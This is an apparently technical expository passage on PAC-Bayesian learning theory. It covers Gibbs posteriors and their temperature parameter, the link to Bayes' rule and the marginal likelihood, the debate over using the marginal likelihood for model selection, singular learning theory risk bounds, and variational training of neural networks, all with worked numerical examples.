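As λ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and the Gibbs posterior approaches the prior. The sample then has no influence, because any KL divergence from the prior would add more to the bound than the better fit could remove. As λ grows, the weight concentrates on the predictors with the lowest empirical risk. For A and C, the weight on A is 0.55 at λ = 20, 0.88 at λ = 200 and 0.99995 at λ = 1,000. If several predictors tie for the lowest risk, they keep their relative prior weights. *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime* (2023) describes the limit of infinite λ as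 a return to ordinary empirical risk minimisation, which picks the predictor that fits the sample best. The prior still has an effect at any λ, since a predictor with no prior weight gets no posterior weight.

For continuous parameters, λ mainly controls the width of the distribution. In *Direct Gibbs posterior inference on risk minimizers*, Martin and Syring (2022) simulate data from a skewed distribution and compute Gibbs posteriors for its 70th percentile, which is about 5.89, with λ equal to 0.1n, 0.5n and n. The posterior is clearly wider for smaller λ, but its centre hardly moves.

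The minimum of the objective, divided by λ, is −(ln Z_λ)/λ. As λ grows from zero, this falls smoothly from the prior's average empirical risk towards the lowest empirical risk of any predictor with prior weight. In the example it falls from 5.5% towards 5%, and is 5.28% at λ = 200. It is a kind of soft minimum of r, and it approaches the true minimum slowly when the prior gives good predictors little weight.

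### Free energy

The objective has an exact counterpart in statistical physics, the free energy. This is the average energy of a system minus its temperature T times its entropy, which measures how widely the distribution over states spreads. Thermal motion spreads the system over many states instead of letting it settle into the one with the lowest energy. The probability of a state with energy E is proportional to e^{−E/T}, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1, and this distribution minimises the free energy among all distributions over states.

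| Statistical physics | Learning |
|---|---|
| State | Predictor θ |
| Energy | Total loss on the sample, nr(θ) |
| Temperature | n/λ |
| Entropy | −KL(ρ‖π) |
| Partition function | Z_λ |
| Free energy | nr(ρ) + (n/λ)KL(ρ‖π) |

The free energy in the last row is the objective multiplied by n/λ. Some writers take the mean loss as the energy, which makes the temperature 1/λ. The entropy entry, −KL(ρ‖π), equals the ordinary entropy of ρ minus the constant ln M when the prior is uniform over M predictors. At low temperature, where λ is large, the posterior concentrates on the best-fitting predictors, and at high temperature it spreads over everything the prior allows. Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) is subtitled *The Thermodynamics of Statistical Learning*.

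Differentiating −ln Z_λ with respect to λ gives r(ρ_λ), the empirical risk of the Gibbs posterior. Differentiating again gives minus the variance of r(θ) under ρ_λ. The empirical risk of the Gibbs posterior therefore never rises as λ increases, and it falls fastest where the posterior mixes predictors with very different empirical risks. In physics, the variance of the energy determines the specific heat, the rate at which a body's energy changes with temperature, and *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) applies this concept to Bayesian models. The first derivative also helps when Z_λ is too hard to calculate directly, as it often is. One can sample from the Gibbs posterior at a series of weights between 0 and λ, record the empirical risk at each, and integrate over the weights to estimate −ln Z_λ.

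The parallel with physics is mathematical, and two differences limit it. *Statistical physics, Bayesian inference and neural information processing* (2023) notes that the energy in learning grows with the number of examples, whereas in physics it grows with the size of the system, and that the Gibbs distribution arises without reference to any particular training algorithm. A gas reaches equilibrium through collisions, but an ordinary training run need not end in a draw from ρ_λ. The identity specifies the optimal distribution, but not how to produce it or approximate it within a restricted family.

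### Other routes to the same distribution

Tong Zhang arrived at the Gibbs posterior in 2006 while studying how to estimate probability densities. Zhang, in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, measures the complexity of a randomised estimator by its KL divergence from the prior and calls the resulting method information complexity minimisation. Others, including Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, call the same minimisation problem information risk minimisation. Martin and Syring state the inequality behind it. For any rule that chooses ρ from the sample,

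E_S E_ρ[R̃(θ)] ≤ E_S[r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ], where R̃(θ) = −(n/λ) ln E[e^{−λℓ/n}]

and ℓ is the loss of θ on one new example. Zhang proposed choosing ρ to make the bracket on the right as small as possible, which again gives the Gibbs posterior.

The inequality has no Hoeffding term and needs no upper limit on the loss, because R̃ already contains the exponential average that Hoeffding's lemma would be used to bound. R̃ gives less weight to large losses than the risk R does, and never exceeds it. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma shows that R exceeds R̃ by at most λ/(8n), and adding that amount gives the basic bound averaged over samples. Zhang's derivation has a different aim and different assumptions about the loss, but it also uses change of measure, so the two derivations are less independent than their histories suggest.

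The Gibbs posterior can also be derived from information theory. A learning method can overfit only to the extent that its output depends on the sample, and *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017) bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk using the mutual information between the sample and the output. Minimising the empirical risk with this mutual information as a penalty is hard, because the mutual information depends on the distribution of outputs over all possible samples. For any fixed π, the mutual information is at most the average of KL(ρ‖π) over samples. When this upper bound replaces the mutual information in the penalty, the solution is the Gibbs posterior.

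λ also limits the influence of one example on the Gibbs posterior. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing a single e-mail changes r(θ) by at most 1/n. This changes e^{−λr(θ)} by a factor of at most e^{λ/n}, and Z_λ by at most the same factor. The probability of any outcome therefore changes by a factor of at most e^{2λ/n}, a property known as differential privacy. With λ = 200 and n = 1,000, this factor is 1.49.

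Each of these arguments gives a Gibbs posterior for every positive λ, so none of them determines which value to use. The same is true of a further derivation based on the coherent updating of beliefs.

### What the Gibbs posterior is guaranteed

The bound certifies a number after the user has seen the data. It does not show whether the Gibbs posterior will do well compared with the best predictor available, or how fast it improves with more data. An oracle inequality answers these questions by comparing its risk with what someone who knew the true risks could achieve. Chérief-Abdellatif (2025), in *PAC-Bayes Meets Variational Inference*, derives one from the version of the bound that averages over samples, for losses between 0 and 1:

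E_S[R(ρ)] ≤ E_S[r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ] + λ/(8n).

First, let ρ be the Gibbs posterior. On every sample it minimises the expression in brackets, so that expression is no larger than it would be for any fixed distribution chosen without the data. For a fixed distribution ρ, the average of r(ρ) over samples is simply R(ρ). Hence

E_S[R(ρ_λ)] ≤ min over ρ of {R(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ} + λ/(8n).

The right side no longer contains the empirical risk. We cannot compute it, because it depends on the true risk R, but we can bound it from above by substituting a convenient ρ.

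Let θ* be a predictor with the lowest risk, and let B be the set of predictors whose risk is within ε of it. Take ρ to be the prior restricted to B and rescaled. Its risk is at most R(θ*) + ε. Inside B its ratio to the prior is always 1/π(B), so its KL divergence is ln(1/π(B)). The excess risk of the Gibbs posterior, E_S[R(ρ_λ)] − R(θ*), is therefore at most

ε + ln(1/π(B))/λ + λ/(8n).

To go further, we need to know how much weight the prior gives to near-optimal predictors. The prior-mass condition says that π(B) is at least (ε/c)^d for some positive constants c and d. Alquier requires this only for ε below some threshold. The second term is then at most d ln(c/ε)/λ, and ε = d/λ minimises its sum with ε. The result is

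E_S[R(ρ_λ)] − R(θ*) ≤ d ln(ecλ/d)/λ + λ/(8n).

As in the basic bound, a larger λ shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. If λ is proportional to √n, both terms shrink roughly as n^(−1/2), apart from a logarithm in the first. With d = 2, c = 1 and λ = 9√n, the excess risk is at most 7.7 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.94 points for 100,000. The constant of proportionality also matters, since using λ = √n instead raises the bound for 1,000 examples to 24 points.

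By Markov's inequality, the posterior also puts, on average over samples, at most a tenth of its weight on predictors whose excess risk is more than ten times the limit. With 100,000 examples, these are the predictors more than 9.4 points worse than the best.

If λ is proportional to n, the term λ/(8n) does not shrink as n grows, so the argument does not show that the excess risk goes to zero. Martin and Syring prove that the Gibbs posterior can still concentrate around the best predictor in this case. They assume that the empirical risk converges to the true risk uniformly over all predictors, that predictors far from the best one have clearly higher risk, and that the prior gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the optimum. Their theorem does not give a rate of concentration.

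### What the prior-mass condition asks

In simple cases, d is the number of parameters. Suppose a filter marks an e-mail as spam when the e-mail's score exceeds a threshold θ, scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and a perfect threshold exists. The risk of θ is then its distance from the perfect threshold. A uniform prior gives a weight of at least ε to thresholds within ε of the perfect one, so the condition holds with d = 1 and c = 1. With more parameters, the set of good predictors shrinks in every direction as ε decreases, so the exponent d is larger.

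As with the basic bound, the limit depends on the total prior weight on good predictors, not on the number of bad ones. For the million filters with equal prior weights and 1,000 e-mails, the limit on the excess risk at the best λ is 8.3 percentage points if one filter is best and 4.8 if 10,000 are equally good.

For neural networks, the exponent d can differ greatly from the number of parameters. If the risk rises as the square of the distance from a single best setting, good predictors fill a ball of radius proportional to √ε, and d is half the number of parameters. Wang and Yang study models in which many parameter settings give the same predictor. In these models, the corresponding exponent, which singular learning theory calls the real log canonical threshold, can be far below half the number of parameters.

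A two-parameter case shows why. Let a and b have a uniform prior between −1 and 1. If the excess risk is a² + b², the prior gives a weight of 0.00008 to settings with excess risk below 0.0001. If the model multiplies its two parameters and the excess risk is a²b², the weight is 0.056, because only one parameter has to be near zero. Restricting the prior to those settings gives a KL divergence from the original prior of 9.5 in the first case and 2.9 in the second, although both models have two parameters.

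### Higher confidence and faster rates

The oracle inequality above is an average over samples. Alquier also proves a version for the sample in hand, by combining the usual bound with its counterpart in the other direction. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ρ_λ) ≤ min over ρ of {R(ρ) + 2[KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ)]/λ} + λ/(4n).

The rate is the same, but the constants are worse. For the million filters with a single best one, the bound on the excess risk rises from 8.3 to 18.7 points at δ = 0.05.

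The n^(−1/2) rate is the best possible in the worst case, but many problems are easier. Alquier gives a condition, called Bernstein's condition, under which the excess risk falls roughly as 1/n. It requires that, for every predictor, the average squared difference between its loss and that of θ* on the same example is at most K times its excess risk. A predictor that is almost as good as θ* must then make almost the same mistakes. If θ* makes no mistakes, the condition holds under 0-1 loss with K = 1. The proof replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which uses the variance, and this allows λ to be a fixed fraction of n. For the million filters, when the best one is perfect, the limit becomes 4 ln(1,000,000)/n. That is 5.5 points with 1,000 e-mails. With 100,000 it is 0.055 points, compared with 0.83 from the earlier argument.

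With continuous parameters, a factor of ln n remains, because the KL divergence compares the posterior with a prior spread over predictors that the data soon rule out. Catoni's localisation technique removes this factor by using a prior proportional to π(θ)e^{−βR(θ)}, a Gibbs distribution built on the true risk. This prior is valid because it depends on the unknown data distribution but not on the sample, and it gives more weight to predictors with low true risk. Alquier's simplified version assumes the Bernstein condition and that the average excess risk under this prior is at most d/β for every β. The excess risk of the Gibbs posterior is then at most 12d/n times the larger of 2K and 1. The localised prior cannot be computed, but for bounds meant for real data, Catoni replaces the divergence from it with one that involves only the empirical risk.

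## Bayes' rule and the marginal likelihood as the case of log loss

With log loss and λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior, and the minimum of λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) is the negative log marginal likelihood. Bayesian statisticians use the marginal likelihood to compare models, and researchers disagree about whether its link to PAC-Bayes bounds supports that practice.

### Substituting log loss

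If θ gives probability p(y | x, θ) to the label y that occurred, its log loss on that example is −ln p(y | x, θ). The loss is 0 for a forecast of 100%, 0.69 for 50% and 4.6 for 1%.

The likelihood of n independent examples is the product of their n probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum of losses, which is n times the mean loss r(θ), so

p(data | θ) = e^{−nr(θ)}.

Setting λ = n in the formula for the Gibbs posterior gives

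ρ_n(θ) = π(θ) e^{−nr(θ)} / Z_n = π(θ) p(data | θ) / Z = p(θ | data).

Z_n is the average of e^{−nr(θ)} under the prior, which is the marginal likelihood Z. For the Bayesian posterior ρ, the variational identity becomes

nr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) = −ln Z,

and every other distribution gives a larger sum. Bayes' rule therefore solves an optimisation problem in which the total log loss and the KL divergence have equal weight. Any other λ amounts to raising the likelihood to the power λ/n.

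The Gibbs posterior for 0-1 loss is also a Bayesian posterior under a model in which each label differs from the correct filter's output with probability ε. Under this model, each mistake multiplies a filter's relative likelihood by ε/(1 − ε). The corresponding factor in the Gibbs posterior is e^{−λ/n}, so the two agree when λ/n = ln((1 − ε)/ε). Germain and colleagues credit this interpretation of λ to Lacoste's 2015 thesis. For the 1,000 e-mails, λ = 200 corresponds to an assumed error rate of 45%. An assumed rate of 5%, the rate filter A achieved, corresponds to λ = 2,944.

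### An example with two coins

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.5 or 0.8, the prior gives each value a weight of 0.5, and ten tosses produce eight heads in a particular order.

| Heads-probability | Mean log loss, r | Total log loss, nr | Likelihood | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 6.931 | 0.00098 | 0.127 |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 5.004 | 0.00671 | 0.873 |

The marginal likelihood is the average of the two likelihoods, 0.00384, so −ln Z is 5.561. The posterior's expected total log loss is 5.249 and its KL divergence from the prior is 0.312, and these also sum to 5.561. Putting all the weight on 0.8 would lower the loss to 5.004 but raise the KL divergence to 0.693, for a sum of 5.697. Keeping the prior would give a sum of 5.968.

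Forecasting the tosses one at a time also gives 5.561. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is 0.65, the average of the two coins' probabilities. After one head, the weight on 0.8 rises to 0.615 and the probability of another head rises to 0.685. The product of these two forecasts is 0.445, which is also the prior average of 0.5² and 0.8². Multiplying the forecast probabilities of all ten observed outcomes gives Z, whatever the order of heads and tails. So −ln Z is the total log loss of a forecaster who starts from the prior and updates by Bayes' rule after every toss.

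### How researchers found the connection

Germain and colleagues trace the connection through several earlier works. Soon after McAllester's first theorems, Matthias Seeger used PAC-Bayes to bound the errors of Gaussian process classifiers, which are Bayesian models that place a prior directly on functions. In his 2003 thesis, he noted that the log marginal likelihood involves a trade-off similar to that in the PAC-Bayes theorem. His observation concerned classification and used another form of the bound.

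In 2006, Arindam Banerjee showed that the change-of-measure inequality underlies both the early PAC-Bayes bounds and a known bound on the log loss of Bayesian forecasters. The forecasting bound concerns loss on the observed sequence, not on future data. In the same year, Zhang observed that log loss turns the Gibbs posterior into the Bayesian posterior. Neither discussed the marginal likelihood.

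Peter Grünwald's *The Safe Bayesian* (2012) built on Zhang's inequality to choose λ from the data when the model is wrong. It included the fact that −ln Z equals the sum of log loss and KL divergence, but no explicit bound on the loss for new data. Germain and colleagues gave one in 2016 and applied it to model selection.

### A risk bound that depends on the marginal likelihood

Suppose the log loss varies over a range of width C. Putting the Bayesian posterior and λ = n into the basic bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

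R(ρ) ≤ −ln(Zδ)/n + C²/8.

The bound depends on the observed data only through the marginal likelihood Z, so a higher Z always makes the bound smaller. Germain and colleagues derive the corresponding result from Catoni's form of the bound, and their result also depends on the data only through Z.

In the coin example, the lowest possible loss is 0.223 and the highest is 1.609, so C is 1.386. With δ = 0.05, the bound on the expected log loss of a future toss is 0.856 + 0.240 = 1.10. This is a weak guarantee, since always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.69. With 800 heads in 1,000 tosses, the bound falls to 0.74, but 0.24 of that is the constant C²/8, which does not shrink with more data.

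For unbounded log loss, as in regression, Germain and colleagues use their sub-gamma condition, with variance factor s² and scale c, to obtain

R(ρ) ≤ −ln(Zδ)/n + s²/(2(1 − c)).

The proof has a gap when the prior covers predictors with arbitrarily large losses. All n losses come from the same θ, so the calculation should multiply the n exponential factors first and then average over the prior. Germain and colleagues average each factor first and then multiply, which can give too small a number. The bound holds if every θ satisfies the sub-gamma condition with the same s² and c. No such constants exist for linear regression with a normal prior, because the losses grow without limit as the weights do.

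*Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (Shalaeva, Fakhrizadeh Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) averages in the correct order. With a normal prior, its expression is finite only when λ is below a threshold that depends on the variances of the prior and the inputs. When λ = n, this threshold limits the sample size. A prior that restricts the size of the weights avoids the problem but may make the constant in the bound larger.

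The threshold affects an experiment in which Germain and colleagues compared bounds on simulated data. They drew inputs with 20 normally distributed components, generated outputs from a linear rule plus noise, and used samples of 10 to 1,000,000 examples. The sub-gamma bound stayed about 0.14 above the true expected loss and was the tightest of the three plotted, up to about a million examples. But for the prior Germain and colleagues used, Shalaeva and colleagues' expression becomes infinite at 200 examples, so the theorem does not support the values plotted beyond that size, although they stayed above the true loss.

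Germain and colleagues computed the other bounds with losses cut off below 1 and above 4. The basic bound with λ = √n converges to the true loss, but it gave good guarantees only from about 100,000 examples, and the Bayesian posterior does not minimise it. With λ = n, the basic bound gave values between 5.8 and 6.4, while the best predictor has an expected loss of about 1.3. Much of that excess came from using (b − a)²/2 as the constant for losses between a and b. The sharper constant (b − a)²/8, which Shalaeva and colleagues use, would lower these values by about 3.4.

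### Occam's razor

Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. The marginal likelihood includes a version of it. A model's probabilities for all possible data sets must sum to one, so a model that could produce many different data sets assigns only a little probability to each.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, illustrate this with two models of data on a straight line. One is a line through the origin, and the other is a polynomial with terms up to x¹⁰⁰. Both have a standard normal prior on every coefficient. The polynomial can fit the data too, but coefficients drawn from its prior rarely produce a straight line, so its marginal likelihood is much lower.

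Germain and colleagues explain the same effect in PAC-Bayesian terms. A flexible model's posterior has to move further from the prior to reach the parameters that fit the data, which makes the KL divergence larger.

"PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference" illustrates how the marginal likelihood, Z, trades off empirical risk against KL divergence by repeating an experiment from Christopher Bishop's machine learning textbook. The experiment used Bayesian linear regression, for which the posterior and Z have exact formulas, to fit 15 noisy points from a sine curve with polynomials of degree 1 to 7. The marginal likelihood was highest for degree 3. The empirical risk fell sharply from degree 2 to degree 3 and only slightly afterwards, while the KL divergence rose with every degree. On 1,000 new points, the loss tended to increase above degree 4, so the marginal likelihood led to a sensible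 choice here. However, a single sample of 15 points cannot show how often it will do so.

### Choosing a model or averaging over several

A union bound over L candidate models replaces δ with δ/L. The PAC-Bayesian bound for model i is then −ln(δZ_i/L)/n plus a constant, where Z_i is the model's marginal likelihood. If the constant is the same for every model, the model with the highest marginal likelihood has the lowest bound.

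A Bayesian can instead put a prior over the models and keep all of them, weighted by their posterior probabilities. With equal prior weights, the sum of the Z_i then replaces the largest Z_i. If each coin is a model, the part of the bound without δ is 5.697 when we choose the 0.8 coin and 5.561 when we average, a difference of 0.014 per toss over ten tosses. In general, the difference per observation is at most (ln L)/n.

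Germain and colleagues take this as support for the Bayesian advice to average models, but the support is weak. A sum of positive numbers always exceeds the largest of them, so the averaged bound would be lower on any data. The bound also limits the expected loss of a model drawn at random, which cannot be lower than the loss of the best single model. Combining the models' forecasts can give a lower loss than the best single model, but comparing the two bounds does not measure that benefit.

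### The dispute over model selection

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the marginal likelihood is often a poor guide to which trained model will predict best, because it measures how probable the training data were under the prior, not how well the posterior will predict new data. But they endorse using the marginal likelihood to test fixed hypotheses, such as general relativity against rival explanations of Mercury's orbit.

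The one-at-a-time forecasts make the difference clear. The log marginal likelihood is the sum

ln Z = Σ ln p(yᵢ | the examples before i),

and its first terms score the forecasts of a model that has seen almost no data. Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove an equivalent result for cross-validation, the practice of fitting a model to part of the data and testing it on the rest. The log marginal likelihood corresponds to cross-validation averaged over every possible size of the held-out part. With 100 examples, forecasts based on 5 of them count as much as forecasts based on 95.

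If we estimate the mean of a normal distribution from 100 observations, widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 divides the marginal likelihood by about 100. The posterior and its predictions hardly change, because the data outweigh both priors. Lotfi and colleagues show that a narrow prior in the wrong place can have a higher marginal likelihood than a wide one that leads to better predictions.

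In another of their experiments, the data come from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, plus noise. They compared a model with all nine frequencies to one with only the first three, giving every coefficient a standard normal prior. At 100 data points, ln Z was 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 53.8 for the three-frequency model, so the marginal likelihood favoured the smaller model by tens of billions to one, even though it cannot represent the true function. The nine-frequency model predicted better from about 50 points onwards, but its marginal likelihood was lower until the sample reached 297 points.

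Lotfi and colleagues then gave the higher frequencies smaller prior variances, matching the way they had generated the data. The nine-frequency model's marginal likelihood rose to about the level of the simpler model's, while its predictions barely changed. Its earlier low marginal likelihood had come from the prior and had little to do with the fitted model's predictions.

They also trained 25 convolutional and residual networks on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 image datasets. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with a higher marginal likelihood tended to be more accurate. With wider priors, the correlation became negative, although the networks' accuracy barely changed. Tuning a separate prior width for each layer made the correlation positive again.

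This evidence is less direct because nobody can calculate Z exactly for such networks. Lotfi and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around one good setting of the weights. They acknowledge that it ignores other good settings and penalises models with many parameters too heavily, so some of the negative correlation may come from the approximation. The calculations for the sine and cosine waves were exact and show the same kind of failure.

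#### The conditional marginal likelihood

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the first m − 1 terms of the sum. This is equivalent to using the posterior from the first m − 1 examples as the prior for the rest. The result depends on the order of the data, so they average it over several orderings when the data set is small.

In the wave experiment, the conditional marginal likelihood was higher for the correct model. For the image networks, it correlated positively with accuracy under both narrow and wide priors. The exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the correlation. The conditional version also worked better for tuning deep kernels, which combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, especially when data were scarce.

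The conditional marginal likelihood can also fail. Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, separates two reasons why a model may predict badly. Its prior may conflict with the data, which matters less as the data accumulate, or the model may be unable to represent the truth, which more data do not fix. If the model closer to the truth has the worse prior, both versions of the marginal likelihood can be higher for the other model until the sample is large. Kirsch found that the conditional version failed in this way in a small binary regression task.

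#### Why a valid bound can rank models badly

The PAC-Bayes bound remains valid in all these cases, because an upper bound can be lower for the worse of two models. For example, one model might have a true error rate of 5% and a bound of 30%, while another has a true error rate of 10% and a bound of 20%. In the wave experiment, −(ln Z)/n was 0.25 lower for the model that predicted worse. The nine-frequency model had the larger KL divergence, which loosens its bound but does not increase its loss on new data.

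Searching for a prior with a high marginal likelihood also violates the bound's requirement that the prior be chosen without the data. If the search covers a finite list of models, adding the logarithm of their number to the KL term corrects for this. In practice, people often adjust the prior continuously, which amounts to searching an infinite set, and this correction then gives no guarantee. Lotfi and colleagues show the danger with a Gaussian process whose prior mean is a small neural network. After they tuned the network to maximise the marginal likelihood, the model fitted its 50 training points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. In principle, a user can avoid this problem by also placing a prior over the adjustable settings and including the choice of settings in the KL divergence.

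*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites the bound of Germain and colleagues in defence of the marginal likelihood. It concludes that a model chosen by its marginal likelihood, with correct Bayesian inference, is guaranteed to perform well on new data, though it describes the debate as "far from concluded". The claim of a guarantee is too strong, because a model can have a higher marginal likelihood than the others and still have a bound too loose to be useful.

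*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) provides better support for the marginal likelihood in a large experiment. It uses a version of McAllester's 1998 bound for predictors that make no mistakes on the sample. The relevant marginal likelihood is then the prior probability of drawing a predictor that gets every training label right. If this probability is e^{−1000} for 10,000 examples, the Langford–Seeger form with δ = 0.05 limits the error rate to 9.6%.

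Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their bound in more than 1,000 experiments, using 19 network designs and five image collections. It tracked changes in actual error across designs, data sets and sample sizes, but could not capture the effects of network width or the training algorithm. They attribute its success to considering the functions that networks compute rather than their individual weights.

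This may explain part of the disagreement, since the Laplace approximation works with weights and penalises their number. The two studies also address different questions, because much of the variation that Valle-Pérez and Louis predict comes from changes in the data, and the data are fixed when someone chooses a model for a given sample. Together, the results suggest that the marginal likelihood can be informative under a reasonable prior, but that users should check their choice of model on held-out data.

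### How the marginal likelihood changes with sample size

For a model with adjustable parameters, −ln Z is roughly the total log loss of the best-fitting predictor plus an extra loss from not knowing that predictor in advance. The best-fitting predictor's loss grows in proportion to n, while the extra loss grows only in proportion to ln n.

If the coin's probability of heads has a uniform prior on [0, 1], the marginal likelihood of a particular sequence of n tosses is 1/(n + 1) divided by the number of such sequences with the same count of heads. When 80% of the tosses are heads, −ln Z exceeds the log loss of the best-fitting coin by 1.20 after 10 tosses, 2.31 after 100, 3.45 after 1,000 and 4.60 after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in the data adds about 1.15, which is half of ln 10.

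The factor of one half arises because the posterior's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and so does the share of the prior that still fits the data. With d parameters, the share shrinks like n^(−d/2), so its negative logarithm grows like (d/2) ln n. The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978, uses this expression as its penalty. The nine-frequency model eventually had the higher marginal likelihood because the penalty for its 12 extra parameters grows no faster than 6 ln n, while the benefit of its better fit grows in proportion to n.

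This calculation applies to regular models, in which the risk rises quadratically in every direction from a single best setting. For singular models, in which many settings give the same predictor, Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces d/2 with the real log canonical threshold, here written κ. The cost becomes

κ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows,

where m is a whole number, usually small, that also depends on the model's geometry. κ is never larger than d/2.

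The earlier example, with parameters a and b both uniform between −1 and 1, shows how large the difference is. The table gives minus the logarithm of the prior average of e^{−n × excess risk}, which approximates the penalty.

| n | Excess risk a² + b² (κ = 1, m = 1) | Excess risk a²b² (κ = 1/2, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.85 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 9.45 | 3.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.06 | 4.96 |

### Risk bounds from singular learning theory

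Wang and Yang (April 2026) turn this term into a bound on the risk of the Gibbs posterior. Watanabe's formula holds as n tends to infinity and gives no explicit size for its random remainder. Wang and Yang assume a form of Bernstein's condition that limits the exponential moments of the excess loss, which lets them bound the true and empirical risks in terms of each other. They combine these two bounds to replace the random integral in Z with one that involves only the true risk, to which singular learning theory applies directly.

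With probability at least 1 − δ, the average excess risk under the Gibbs posterior is at most

[2/((1 − Vλ/(2n))λ)] × [κ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + ln(2/δ) + C₀].

V is the constant in their version of Bernstein's condition, and C₀ does not depend on n. If λ is a sufficiently small fixed fraction of n, the bound shrinks like (ln n)/n, and the number of parameters affects the leading term only through κ.

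The restriction on λ can exclude Bayes' rule. For regression with squared loss, predictions between −1 and 1, and normal noise of variance 1, the theorem requires λ < n/18. Bayes' rule with the correct noise model corresponds to λ = n/2. The theorem therefore covers only posteriors that give the data less than a ninth of the weight that Bayes' rule gives them.

The first application is matrix completion, the task of filling in a large table from some of its entries, such as users' ratings of films. The usual method writes the table as the product of two narrower matrices that share an inner dimension H. If the true table has rank r, meaning that r underlying factors determine it, and it has many more rows than columns, Wang and Yang show that

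κ = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2

for d₁ rows and d₂ columns. With 10,000 users, 100 films, a true rank of 5 and H = 20, κ is 25,950. Half the number of parameters in the two matrices is 101,000. The bound thus adapts to the true rank, although the user does not know it.

The constant limits the practical value of this result. Wang and Yang show that it is at most of order H²(d₁ + d₂) times a logarithm, which is more than 60 million in this example if the unstated factor is 1, while κ ln n is only about 340,000 with 500,000 observed ratings. Unless the actual constant is far smaller than their estimate, it dominates the bound at any realistic sample size. κ is also hard to estimate from data because it depends on the unknown rank. Drton and Plummer proposed a version of the Bayesian information criterion for singular models in 2017 to address this problem.

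For neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, Wang and Yang use an upper bound on κ that Nagayasu and Watanabe proved in 2023. The bound is half the number of parameters in a smaller network that computes the true function. Suppose the labels come from a network with ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, plus noise. That network has 61 parameters, so κ is at most 30.5. The bound stays the same if the user fits a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which has more than a million parameters.

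Under this result, the leading term of the bound can stay small as the fitted network grows. But the result assumes that the fitted network can represent the true function exactly, and the term independent of n may still depend on the fitted network's size.

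## Variational training and guarantees for neural networks

The Gibbs posterior minimises a PAC-Bayes bound, but nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network of useful size. Its formula contains Z_λ, the average of e^{−λr(θ)} under the prior over all settings of the weights. A small image classifier may have 471,000 weights. Trying only two values for each weight would mean testing 2^{471,000} networks, a number with more than 140,000 digits.

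Markov chain Monte Carlo methods can sample from the Gibbs posterior without computing Z_λ. They move through the space of weights in small random steps and visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, in which Z_λ cancels. But Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015) warn in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* that these methods are often too slow for large data sets. Samples alone would not certify a network either, because the bound includes the KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior, −ln Z_λ − λr(ρ_λ), which still requires Z_λ.

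### Searching within a simpler family

Variational approximation replaces the exact minimiser, the Gibbs posterior ρ_λ, with the member of a simpler family F that has the smallest KL(ρ‖ρ_λ). The user chooses a family that is easy to sample from and has a formula for KL(ρ‖π). The search does not require Z_λ, because by the variational identity KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) differs from λr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π) only by ln Z_λ, which is the same for every ρ. Minimising KL(ρ‖ρ_λ) over F is therefore equivalent to minimising the basic bound over F. Restricting the search to F raises the bound by KL(ρ‖ρ_λ)/λ, but the bound stays valid however poor the approximation is.

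For neural networks, the usual family consists of Gaussian distributions with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight and no correlations between weights. Suppose the Gibbs posterior for two weights is Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The closest uncorrelated Gaussian has standard deviations of only 0.44, and its KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior is 0.83. At λ = 200, this adds 0.4 percentage points to the bound. If the Gibbs posterior instead has two equal, well-separated peaks, a Gaussian that matches one of them has a divergence of ln 2, which adds 0.35 points. In both cases the approximation badly understates the uncertainty about the weights, which is a problem for Bayesian inference but makes the bound only slightly worse.

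In a large network, such losses can add up. Reordering the 600 units of a hidden layer gives 600! settings of the weights that compute the same function. If the prior is unchanged by this reordering and the posterior's peaks around these settings do not overlap, a Gaussian around one of them has a KL divergence from the Gibbs posterior of at least ln(600!), about 3,240.

### The evidence lower bound

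Under log loss with λ = n, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. Changing the signs in the variational identity then gives

E_ρ[ln p(data | θ)] − KL(ρ‖π) = ln Z − KL(ρ‖p(θ | data)).

The left side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It never exceeds ln Z, the log of the marginal likelihood (or evidence), and the gap is the KL divergence of the approximation from the true posterior. Variational Bayesian inference maximises the ELBO, which is the same as minimising the PAC-Bayes objective nr(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π).

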